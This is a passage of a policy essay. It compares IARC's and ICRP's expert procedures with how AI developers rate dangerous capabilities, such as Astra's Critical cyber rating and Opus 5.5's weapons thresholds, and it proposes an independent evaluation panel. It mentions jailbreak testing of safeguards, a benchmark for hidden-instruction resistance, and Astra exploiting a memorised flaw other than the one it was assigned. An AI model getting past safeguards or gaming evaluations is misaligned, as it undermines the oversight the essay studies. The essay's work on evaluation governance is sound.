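| 1999 | Inadequate | Sufficient | Hormonal effects in rats not relevant to humans | Group 3 |
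| 2025 | Limited | Sufficient | Strong, in experimental systems | Group 2A |

In 1999 IARC moved atrazine to a lower class, even though the animal evidence against it had become stronger, because it interpreted the chemical's effects on hormones differently. In 1991 it had noted that atrazine disturbs the hormonal system and that the tumours in both animals and people were of types associated with hormones, which counted towards putting it in Group 2B. But IARC (1999) concluded that atrazine caused mammary tumours in Sprague-Dawley rats by speeding up the ageing of their reproductive systems. Reproductive ageing works differently in humans, so IARC did not count those tumours. DeMarini and Zahm, in *Atrazine*, add that this mechanism did not involve direct damage to DNA.

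The most recent change followed a meeting of 22 experts from 12 countries, held from 28 October to 4 November 2025 (IARC, 2025). Later that November, they published their verdict in *Carcinogenicity of atrazine, alachlor, and vinclozolin* (2025).

The new human evidence concerned a subtype of non-Hodgkin lymphoma in which part of chromosome 14 has moved to chromosome 18, permanently switching on a gene that stops cells from dying when they should. Two case-control studies found that people exposed to atrazine, or to the group of weedkillers it belongs to, had much higher odds of this subtype. Their odds of lymphoma without the chromosome change were not higher.

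This difference helps rule out faulty memory, which was a problem in the glyphosate studies. Patients might exaggerate their past use of weedkillers, but they did not know which subtype they had, so both groups should have exaggerated about equally. The Working Group also thought other pesticides could not explain such a large increase. It still graded the evidence as limited because it had only two studies with imprecise results and couldn't rule out chance. It found the evidence inadequate for non-Hodgkin lymphoma as a whole.

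The same experts evaluated vinclozolin, a fungicide, and found sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence in experimental systems, just as they had for atrazine. But they judged the human evidence on vinclozolin inadequate, so they put it in Group 2B rather than in 2A with atrazine.

Atrazine moved up because the experts' assessment of the evidence changed, not because of the 2019 criteria. Applied to the 1999 findings, those criteria would still give Group 3. The older criteria would also have put an agent with limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence in Group 2A, as they did with glyphosate.

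Some of that evidence was old. The group read EPA's reviews of unpublished company studies, some of them from the 1980s. Its evidence also included malignant tumours in a second strain of rat, Fischer 344/LATI. In 1999 IARC had found that atrazine did not speed up reproductive ageing in Fischer 344 rats, so the old explanation would not obviously account for those tumours. IARC will need to explain in the full volume how much of its 1999 reasoning still stands, since it kept atrazine in Group 3 for 26 years.

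The two lymphoma studies date from 2001 and 2006, so the main human evidence had been available for 19 years when the group met. IARC has good reasons not to reopen a verdict after every new paper, but a gap that long is hard to defend for a chemical that regularly contaminates drinking water. Throughout it, anyone who looked up atrazine would have found "not classifiable" and no indication that newer studies suggested it might cause cancer.

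### The length of ICRP's revisions

ICRP revises its general recommendations as a whole. According to ICRP, its predecessor issued recommendations from 1928 to 1937, and the next set came in 1950. ICRP issued another set in 1959, which it now calls Publication 1. It adopted later sets in 1965, 1977, 1990 and 2007, so the last three intervals were 12, 13 and 17 years.

ICRP worked on its 2007 recommendations for nine years, from 1998, more than half the time since the previous set. The current revision began in 2021. If it also takes nine years, ICRP will finish in about 2030, 23 years after the 2007 set.

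The long wait before the 2007 recommendations probably did little harm, because ICRP's overall estimate of radiation risk was still fundamentally the same as in 1990, despite much more information. ICRP can also change a single limit between general revisions, as it did for the lens of the eye in 2011.

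## Who judges AI capability thresholds now

AI developers can change their capability thresholds much faster than ICRP changes its dose limits, because each company writes its own and needs nobody else's agreement. As of late 2026, the companies also decide whether a model has crossed these thresholds. Outside organisations test models, advise governments and can issue warnings, but they do not make the decisions that trigger a company's stronger safeguards.

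### OpenAI and the Critical rating of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had reached this preliminary conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. The final rating came 25 days later.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, administers its framework and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model on 3 September, says that the group made a recommendation on Astra's safeguards and that OpenAI's leadership then judged them sufficient for release. It attributes the Critical rating to the company as a whole, so readers can't tell whether the rating was a close decision.

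The evidence came from automated tests and from experts who watched Astra attack real software. The table compares some of Astra's results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

| Test | Run by | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | OpenAI | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | OpenAI | Break into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
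| FrontierCyber | Irregular | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | Carry out long attacks with many steps | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra was clearly the stronger model, but none of these scores corresponds to "Critical". OpenAI gives pass marks for its biology tests but not for its cyber tests. A high score can also mislead. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, where a model must turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had learned about in training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor.

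The most direct evidence came from OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They intervened only to keep the test safe and check the results. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. In a separate test, Astra took control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

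Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reported less alarming results. Astra found serious new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, and both involve hardened targets. The first requires working zero-day exploits in many hardened systems. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches that requirement, but its experts had described only one browser and one operating system.

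The two results may be compatible, since Irregular and OpenAI could mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is a good reason to favor the higher rating. But it published both results without explaining how they fit together. An IARC Working Group that found one study positive and another negative would have to explain in writing why it preferred one.

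Four private firms tested the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI considers its long relationships with these firms an advantage, because testers learn how its systems work, but IARC would treat such a relationship as an interest to declare. All the outside organisations were testers, and OpenAI did not need their agreement to settle the rating.

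OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises the findings for a general reader, and the much longer system card includes a dated log of later corrections. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into and the details of its attacks, because some systems may still be vulnerable. It also withheld its internal report on safeguards, though the card summarises it. These precautions are sensible, but they prevent outsiders from rechecking the most important evidence.

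Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and held back a large training run for future versions until 28 August. A company that wanted only to launch quickly would have had reason to choose a lower rating, although a "Critical" rating also advertises how capable the product is. The conflict of interest is clearer in the other decision OpenAI announced on 1 September, that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It released Astra two days later.

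#### Who sets the pass marks

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests and set the pass marks. It treats Astra as High in this area, meaning the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. Astra passed three of the four tests for that level.

One of those passes depended on how OpenAI scored refusals. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent pass mark. It had refused to answer many of the questions, though, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. That is the cautious way to score, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. Counting only actual answers would have given two passes out of four.

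The Critical level covers models that could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or complete all the engineering without human intervention. OpenAI retired two of its three tests for this level and added three new ones. It set the pass marks for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra failed all four tests, most by a wide margin. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations change a human protein, where the pass mark was 0.60 and a perfect score is 1.

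OpenAI admits that these pass marks are hard to set and expects to change them. It also held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to better understand the threats. The survey and the workshop are the parts of its process that most resemble ICRP, because outside specialists help decide where to set a threshold. The difference is that OpenAI decides whether to take their advice.

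### Anthropic and the weapons thresholds for Opus 5.5

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarises its safety reports, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2.

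Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as a CB-1 model because it found it about as capable as earlier models that it had placed at CB-1 as a precaution, and it applied the same safeguards. It did not establish that Opus 5.5 gives a novice as much help as the threshold describes. Anthropic wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, another September model, that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold. IARC would probably call such evidence "limited", but Anthropic acts on it, much as a regulator might restrict a chemical that is only a probable carcinogen.

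The finding on CB-2 rests more heavily on human judgement. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.1 on Anthropic's evaluations, so the company relied on experts who tried to use the model for relevant work. They reported three weaknesses:

- It struggled to produce genuinely new ideas.
- It sometimes misrepresented published research because it had relied on the abstracts of papers.
- It made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

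Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts. The model's errors would matter less to a team that already had some expertise, since its members might catch them.

The exact wording of CB-2 therefore matters, and Anthropic appears to have changed it earlier in the year. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, the threshold used to describe a model that assists moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now describes one that could substitute for a world-leading specialist throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but as the record describes it, the new threshold looks harder to reach, because a model can be useful to a team without being able to replace its best scientist. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether Opus 5.5 would have crossed the old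 threshold.

*Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, describes a process in which staff comment on the evaluations and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then decides. The notes concern an earlier model, but nothing in Anthropic's summary of Opus 5.5 suggests that anyone outside the company now makes the decision.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested Opus 5.5's ability to carry out AI research, and Anthropic reports that the results agreed with its own. But Anthropic's summary names no outside reviewer for the weapons findings. It also does not identify the experts who tested the model, so readers cannot judge their qualifications or interests as they can with a list of IARC participants.

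Several other verdicts depend on the one about Opus 5.5. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not reach the higher thresholds because it is less capable than Opus 5.5, which does not reach them. It made a similar argument for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October, and used only automated tests to assess that model's ability to help with weapons. This approach saves work, and it is sound if the first verdict is right and the models do rank in that order. But if the experts underestimated Opus 5.5, the mistake could carry over to the smaller models.

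Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader biology safeguards than it gives Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5, although all three have the same rating. In practice, this creates a level between CB-1 and CB-2, which makes a mistake about the higher threshold less dangerous.

### How far the companies' thresholds agree

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar thresholds for biological weapons. Each has a lower level for helping novices with known weapons and a higher one for new weapons, and each put its leading September model at the lower level. Their cyber thresholds have much less in common. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their thresholds and tried to translate them into common measures.

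| Area | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Can the thresholds be aligned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, lower level | High | One threshold | None | Yes, between OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Cyber, higher level | Critical | None | None | Not at present |
| Biological weapons | Has thresholds | Has thresholds | Has thresholds | Too little evidence for a common number |
| Automated AI research | Has thresholds | Has thresholds | Has thresholds | Yes, using the pace of AI progress |

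So only OpenAI could rate Astra "Critical". Anthropic once described a possible cyber threshold but said it did not yet know where to set it, and it dropped the category in February 2026. It still runs cyber tests, and it found that Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.1, had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Anthropic limits access to such models, but no published threshold requires it to. According to the notes on its policy, its decision not to release an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public was also a separate judgement about cyber risk.

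Even the two thresholds that Anterola and colleagues consider alike differ, because OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm the model would cause. This is close to the difference between hazard and risk. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's, for instance if few attackers could access it.

Their proposed common measure for cyber and biological misuse is expected harm. For each type of attack, the yearly harm is

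*harm = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. A further factor adjusts for how the company releases the model. It is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers, less for one with restricted access, and potentially more for one that anybody can download and modify.

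Many attacks have several stages, and *P* is then the product of the chances of getting through each one. An attack with three stages, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. If an AI model raised each chance to 60 per cent, the attack would succeed 21.6 per cent of the time. With 1,000 attempts a year and a loss of $1 million from each success, the expected annual harm would rise by about 73 per cent, from $125 million to $216 million.

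The hard part of the calculation is choosing the inputs. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrative judgements. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. They found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. ICRP could draw on decades of data from atomic bomb survivors, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

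Common wording would still help even if companies did not agree on a common number. The paper cites a METR survey of 12 companies' safety policies, which found that nine had capability thresholds and eight set conditions for halting development. If companies define similar terms differently, one can change its threshold and still claim to meet the same commitment as its rivals. Anterola and colleagues fear that this could lead to a race to the bottom.

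### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union has created the nearest thing to a capability panel. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, and in 2025 the European Commission invited applications for 60 places. The Commission chooses members for their technical expertise. Article 68 requires them to be independent of every AI developer, declare their interests publicly and take instructions from no one. As written, these rules are about as strict as IARC's.

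The panel's main power is to send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do this if it suspects that a general-purpose AI model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The panel has to give its reasons.

The Commission decides what to do about an alert. It can demand documents from the developer, obtain access to the model and evaluate it, and appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model from the market. The panel can ask the Commission to request information on its behalf, but it has no right of its own to examine a model.

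The Act's category is also much broader than the companies' thresholds. A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A model can easily qualify without being able to break into a hardened browser or help someone make a weapon, so a finding of systemic risk would not show whether Astra belongs at Critical. An alert about a concrete risk could be more informative if the panel set out its evidence on that point.

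### Panels that summarise the science

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call and the Assembly appoints them, with no more than two from the same country or institution. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. They produce a yearly summary of existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Their mandate doesn't give them access to unreleased models or require them to judge particular models.

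The *International AI Safety Report* does similar work outside the UN system. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and its writers come mostly from universities and research organisations. An Expert Advisory Panel with representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advises him on the content. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) stress that the panel gives only technical feedback and that neither it nor the report endorses any particular policy.

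Unlike IARC's experts, who write their own text and speak only for themselves, the panel members here represent governments and organisations, and the chair and a separate team of writers produce the text. Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) led the writing of the latest full edition, which lists the writers and their affiliations. This arrangement suits a survey of a whole field, but it would suit a verdict on one company's model less well, because a government might have an interest in that company's success.

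### Testers, embedded evaluators and auditors

Unlike those panels, the UK's AI Security Institute has practical experience of testing unreleased models. It is part of a government department, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations of advanced systems to November 2023. It also helps to build tests that companies use. To measure how well Haiku 5.5 resists hidden instructions, for example, Anthropic used a benchmark that the institute created with its American counterpart and the security firm Gray Swan.

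The institute hires its experts as staff, so civil service rules on private interests apply to them. Developers have no general legal duty to submit a model before release, so the institute depends on agreements with them for access. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. It is not a regulator, and it leaves release decisions to the developers. It can publish worrying results about a named model, but it has no published threshold of its own to compare them with.

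In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to let evaluators from outside organisations work inside their companies, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. These embedded evaluators could watch a company run its tests and see results that it leaves out of its system cards. Their independence would depend on who chose and paid them, and on whether the company could remove them after an unwelcome finding.

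Audits are another way to bring outsiders in, and Illinois's SB 315 is the most relevant example. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and followed its own framework. An audit would catch a developer that ignored its rules, but not one whose rules were too weak. An auditor checking the rating of Opus 5.5 against Anthropic's policy, for example, would have used the policy's current wording of CB-2 as the standard.

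### The missing verdict

The table compares the main bodies with IARC and ICRP.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Rules on interests | Access to evidence | Verdict on a named model or agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company | Decision-makers work for the developer | Full access to its models | Yes |
| Anthropic | The company | Decision-makers work for the developer | Full access to its models | Yes |
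| EU scientific panel | European Commission | Independent of developers, with public declarations | Through the Commission | No, but it can issue an alert |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Members disclose conflicts | Existing research | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments and organisations are represented on its advisory panel | Publishes writers' affiliations | Existing research | No |
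| UK AI Security Institute | UK government, as employer | Civil service rules | Tests models by agreement with developers | Publishes results, but no ruling on a threshold |
| IARC Working Group | IARC | No conflicts allowed, with declarations published | Public studies | Yes |
| ICRP | ICRP | Code of ethics, with no declarations in its annual report | Mainly published research | No, it recommends limits |

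Among the AI bodies, only the developers issue verdicts on whether a named model has reached a specific dangerous capability. No group of experts independent of the developers fills IARC's role, with both access to the models and the task of publishing a reasoned judgement on them. The European Commission could come close by evaluating a model after an alert, but it would be a regulator deciding whether to intervene, and IARC keeps that decision separate from the science.

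ICRP's role is also mostly unfilled in AI. The EU has set a legal threshold for systemic risk, but nobody recommends a common level of cyber or biological capability that every developer should treat as too dangerous without stronger safeguards. Without such a level, an independent panel that wanted to judge Astra today would have to borrow OpenAI's definition of Critical, then decide for itself whether one browser, one operating system and Irregular's mixed results are enough to meet either of the definition's two conditions.

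## Which procedures would suit an AI capability panel

Several people have proposed expert bodies for AI, most of them modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that summarises climate research for governments. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman called for independent experts to tell governments what AI can do now and what is coming. An article from MIT Sloan proposed a global AI observatory on similar lines.

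Others have suggested splitting the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed a multiyear UN process to win governments' support and a separate group, led mainly by independent scientists, to assess the risks of advanced AI every year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts. Trager's *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2024) described a Commission on Frontier AI that would help experts reach a consensus. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* opposed the idea and described the IPCC's own reports as only "supposedly authoritative".

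Researchers have also borrowed from the nuclear industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to set acceptable levels of risk in advance, to have public bodies evaluate the most safety-critical models, and to copy nuclear liability law. These proposals are closer to ICRP's work, but they mainly concern how a government regulates an industry.

A body like the IPCC surveys a whole field, whereas IARC judges one named agent and ICRP recommends specific numbers. None of these proposals appears to take IARC or ICRP as its model, so nobody has yet set out the argument for doing so in detail. It rests on five premises:

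1. Experts can give a verdict on the evidence without deciding what anyone should do about it.
2. The evidence can be made public.
3. Enough qualified experts have no ties to AI developers.
4. Whoever sets a numerical limit has a unit of exposure and knows how harm rises with it.
5. The panel can reach a verdict before it goes out of date.

All five hold fairly well for the chemicals IARC studies and the radiation ICRP studies, but they hold for AI only with some changes to the procedures.

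### Separating the verdict from the decision

IARC keeps its verdict separate from the decision about how to respond. This is harder with a capability threshold, which ties a level of ability to a response in advance. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", for example, it also delayed parts of Astra's release. Panel members who know that their verdict will delay a product may hesitate to give it, or may be more eager to give it if they distrust the company.

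Clear definitions would reduce this problem. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, argue that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and should correspond closely to a particular threat. Experts who see the test results should also be able to agree on whether the model has crossed it. They would rather experts argue about the definition while designing the tests than during the final assessment, when a dispute does more damage.

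OpenAI's definition of Critical falls short of this because it doesn't specify what counts as "many" hardened systems. Before anyone tests the model, a panel could ask for a list of the product types that count and the protections each must have. It could then grade the evidence against that list and leave the choice of safeguards to the developer or a regulator.

Choosing the level is different because it depends on values as well as evidence. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, call it an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (not the OECD post of the same title), identify three choices that no test can settle: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these.

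They consider regulators the most legitimate people to make these choices. The 166 experts surveyed in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. The two views are compatible if a regulator makes the final choice after consulting widely, as ICRP does on its drafts.

Koessler and colleagues also suggest that a regulator or company first choose a tolerable level of risk. Analysts would then model how an AI system could lead to the harm in question and find the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. British nuclear regulators already have such levels. They treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

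ICRP reasoned in much the same order when it set its limit for workers. But ICRP had usable risk estimates, whereas Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates for AI are still highly unreliable. They would therefore use the estimates to inform a capability threshold but not to determine it.

One panel should judge the model and a separate panel should set the threshold. The first could consist of technical specialists without conflicts of interest, while the second should include people who would bear the risks and the costs.

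### Evidence that cannot all be published

An AI panel that followed IARC's rule on unpublished studies would know little about a new model, because its developer holds most of the evidence. Anterola and colleagues point out that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, so others have difficulty verifying that a model has crossed a threshold.

The reports that companies do publish also leave gaps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. No single model report had satisfied it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found a similar weakness in how OpenAI analyzes the ways its models could cause harm. The company consults outsiders while drafting the analysis but approves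 it internally, without having them validate the result.

Some of the evidence is also too dangerous to publish, such as a working attack on a popular browser. Publication can also spoil a test. Gekker and colleagues describe a task in which a model must find a flaw in code. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may have memorized it. If the model has internet access, it can look the flaw up, but without access the test no longer resembles a real attack. IARC doesn't have this problem, because publishing a rat study doesn't change how rats respond in later studies.

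An AI panel could still avoid relying on unchecked results by letting members with security clearance read the full records and rerun a sample of the tests. It should set aside any company result it cannot check, as the glyphosate group did with seven company studies.

Letting outsiders check the verdict is harder. The panel could publish its grades, its reasons and a description of what it withheld, and a separate group of cleared experts could review the withheld material. Readers would still have to trust those reviewers, so this is weaker than IARC's arrangement, but it is better than having to trust the developer.

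Models also change in ways that chemicals do not. Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked for Amazon, tested a model before its release and found that it gave non-experts material help in planning radiological attacks. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters. When the researchers tested it again, it no longer exceeded their criteria. Both findings can be correct because they describe different versions of the model.

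*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the frontier of AI also shifts with a system's tools, permissions and operating environment. A panel should therefore state in its verdict which version of the model it tested, which tools the model could use and whether the model's safeguards were on. The glyphosate dispute involved a simpler form of this problem, because IARC considered commercial weedkillers as well as the pure chemical.

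### Experts without ties to developers

IARC used 17 experts for glyphosate and 29 for talc and acrylonitrile, so an AI panel would probably need about 20 to 30. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, which suggests that enough qualified people exist, but the total doesn't show how many are independent of the developers. Participants qualified through at least two years in a relevant job, which could be at an AI research lab, or at least three substantial research contributions.

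Biologists and security specialists are a better source of independent members, since their professions are much older than the AI industry. Gupta and colleagues recruited 46 technical experts in chemistry, biology, radiation and nuclear science, and 32 specialists in how terrorists and organised criminals operate. Many such people have probably never worked for an AI company, although anyone who helped with Amazon's study would have a tie to declare.

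It may be harder to find independent people who can get the best performance out of a new model. An unskilled tester can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the developer's engineers usually know the model best. Those engineers would suit IARC's Invited Specialist role, where they could explain how to run the model and answer questions without helping to choose a grade.

The role would give less protection than it does at IARC. An industrial hygienist who describes how a factory measured its dust in the 1970s can't change how much dust there was, but an engineer who sets up a test might choose the model version, its instructions and how long it may work. The panel would therefore need its own testers with direct access to the model. The company's engineers could then try to beat the testers' score, and if they succeeded, the panel should use the higher score because it shows what the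 model can do.

An AI panel should also apply any ban on related paid work to Invited Specialists, and make the ban last longer than IARC's, given the dispute over Christopher Portier.

A panel should also consider who funded the research it reviews. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices. Two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure of success before the trial started, and the people assessing the results did not know who had used AI. A panel should count this trial, but record who paid for it and have someone unconnected with it write the summary.

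### Looking for a unit

ICRP can recommend a dose limit because instruments measure the dose and studies of atomic bomb survivors show roughly how cancer risk rises with it. To set a capability threshold in the same way, an AI panel would need a unit of capability and data connecting that unit to harm.

EU law already presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. A US executive order required developers to report at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The US government rescinded that order in January 2025. Training compute is useful as an early warning because developers can estimate it before training begins.

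Compute is a poor basis for a limit. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and most experts in Schuett and colleagues' survey agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risks are unacceptable. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, add that there is no standard way to measure compute.

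Task length comes closer to measuring ability. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR had measured an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

But METR warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours with its current tasks. In March 2026 it had also corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A dosimeter with those faults would be hard to use where the limit mattered most. Task length also doesn't measure danger, because a 16-hour task could be building a website or attacking a bank. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says the length of task that AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, so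 even a limit set at twice the level of today's best model might be reached by spring.

A third candidate, how much a person uses a model, is the closest match to a radiation dose. In Hong and colleagues' trial, participants' total use over eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, one of the laboratory tasks.

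That result does not rule out a relationship. Participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. The researchers tested for the relationship in only one task, and the plausible effects ranged from moderately harmful to very helpful. But the result does not support a limit on how many questions a person may ask. One good answer might also matter more than many poor ones, which would make any dose curve misleading.

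Cybercrime is the most promising area for a numerical limit. Caputo and colleagues argue that the field already has established methods for assessing risk and systems for reporting incidents. They also expect AI to cause minor damage to weak systems before it causes major damage to strong ones, which would give analysts data. They find it much harder to estimate how severe the harm would be if people lost control of an AI system.

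For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the usual rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend, instead of estimating harm. This gives a usable number, but someone would still have to decide how much acceleration is too much.

When no good number exists, Caputo and colleagues suggest defining levels by scenarios, with the full harmful scenario as the highest level and partial versions of it below. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to include a margin of safety for uncertainty. A threshold for biology could therefore be set somewhat below the level of help that experts consider dangerous, so that a developer has time to add safeguards if the tests underestimated the model's abilities.

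### Keeping pace with new models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead in AI capability changed hands about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change hands about 14 times during an IARC evaluation, which takes nearly two years.

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty. A new leading model may be only slightly better than the previous one, and a panel would need a new verdict only when a model might have reached a new level. IARC also spends most of its two years on preparation and editing, and a permanent panel could do much of the preparation in advance.

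Trials with people may cause longer delays than the panel itself. Hong and colleagues ran their trial from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models while the trial was running. It could not have been much shorter, because growing cells and assembling DNA take novices weeks.

ICRP's standing committees are therefore a better model for AI than IARC's temporary groups. A standing panel could give a provisional verdict within about two weeks of getting access to a model, then confirm or change it within three months. OpenAI's own two-stage rating of Astra took 25 days. A large group of experts can also publish between annual editions, as Bengio and colleagues did when they issued updates to the *International AI Safety Report* in October and November 2025.

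Verdicts should also expire, for example after a year or when the developer substantially changes the model, so that none goes unexamined for as long as IARC's verdict on atrazine did. The thresholds would need regular review too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says the same of any legal definition of frontier AI that decides which companies need an audit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the science of testing AI is not fully mature and suggests that improving it may be critical within months. IARC updates its Preamble about every ten years, which would be far too slow for an AI panel.

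Members of a permanent panel may grow sympathetic to companies they meet every month, and may be reluctant to admit that an earlier verdict was wrong. Fixed terms would help, as would asking people who did not work on a disputed verdict to review it.

The panel should also assess only models that already exist. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* points out that AI research, unlike climate science, has no widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting. The predictions that Suleyman wanted would therefore be much less reliable than verdicts on test results.

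### Grading the evidence on IARC's pattern

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) already describes a scheme that sorts AI risks into two categories by the strength of the evidence. The report puts AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. A scheme like IARC's could show which kinds of evidence are growing.

An AI capability panel would need three streams of evidence. Trials with people and real incidents would replace IARC's studies of cancer in humans, tests of models in controlled settings would replace its animal studies, and evidence of component skills, such as finding a flaw in code or correcting a laboratory protocol, would replace its evidence on mechanisms. The grades below use IARC's terms and decision table only as an illustration, and a real panel might choose others.

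#### Biological uplift

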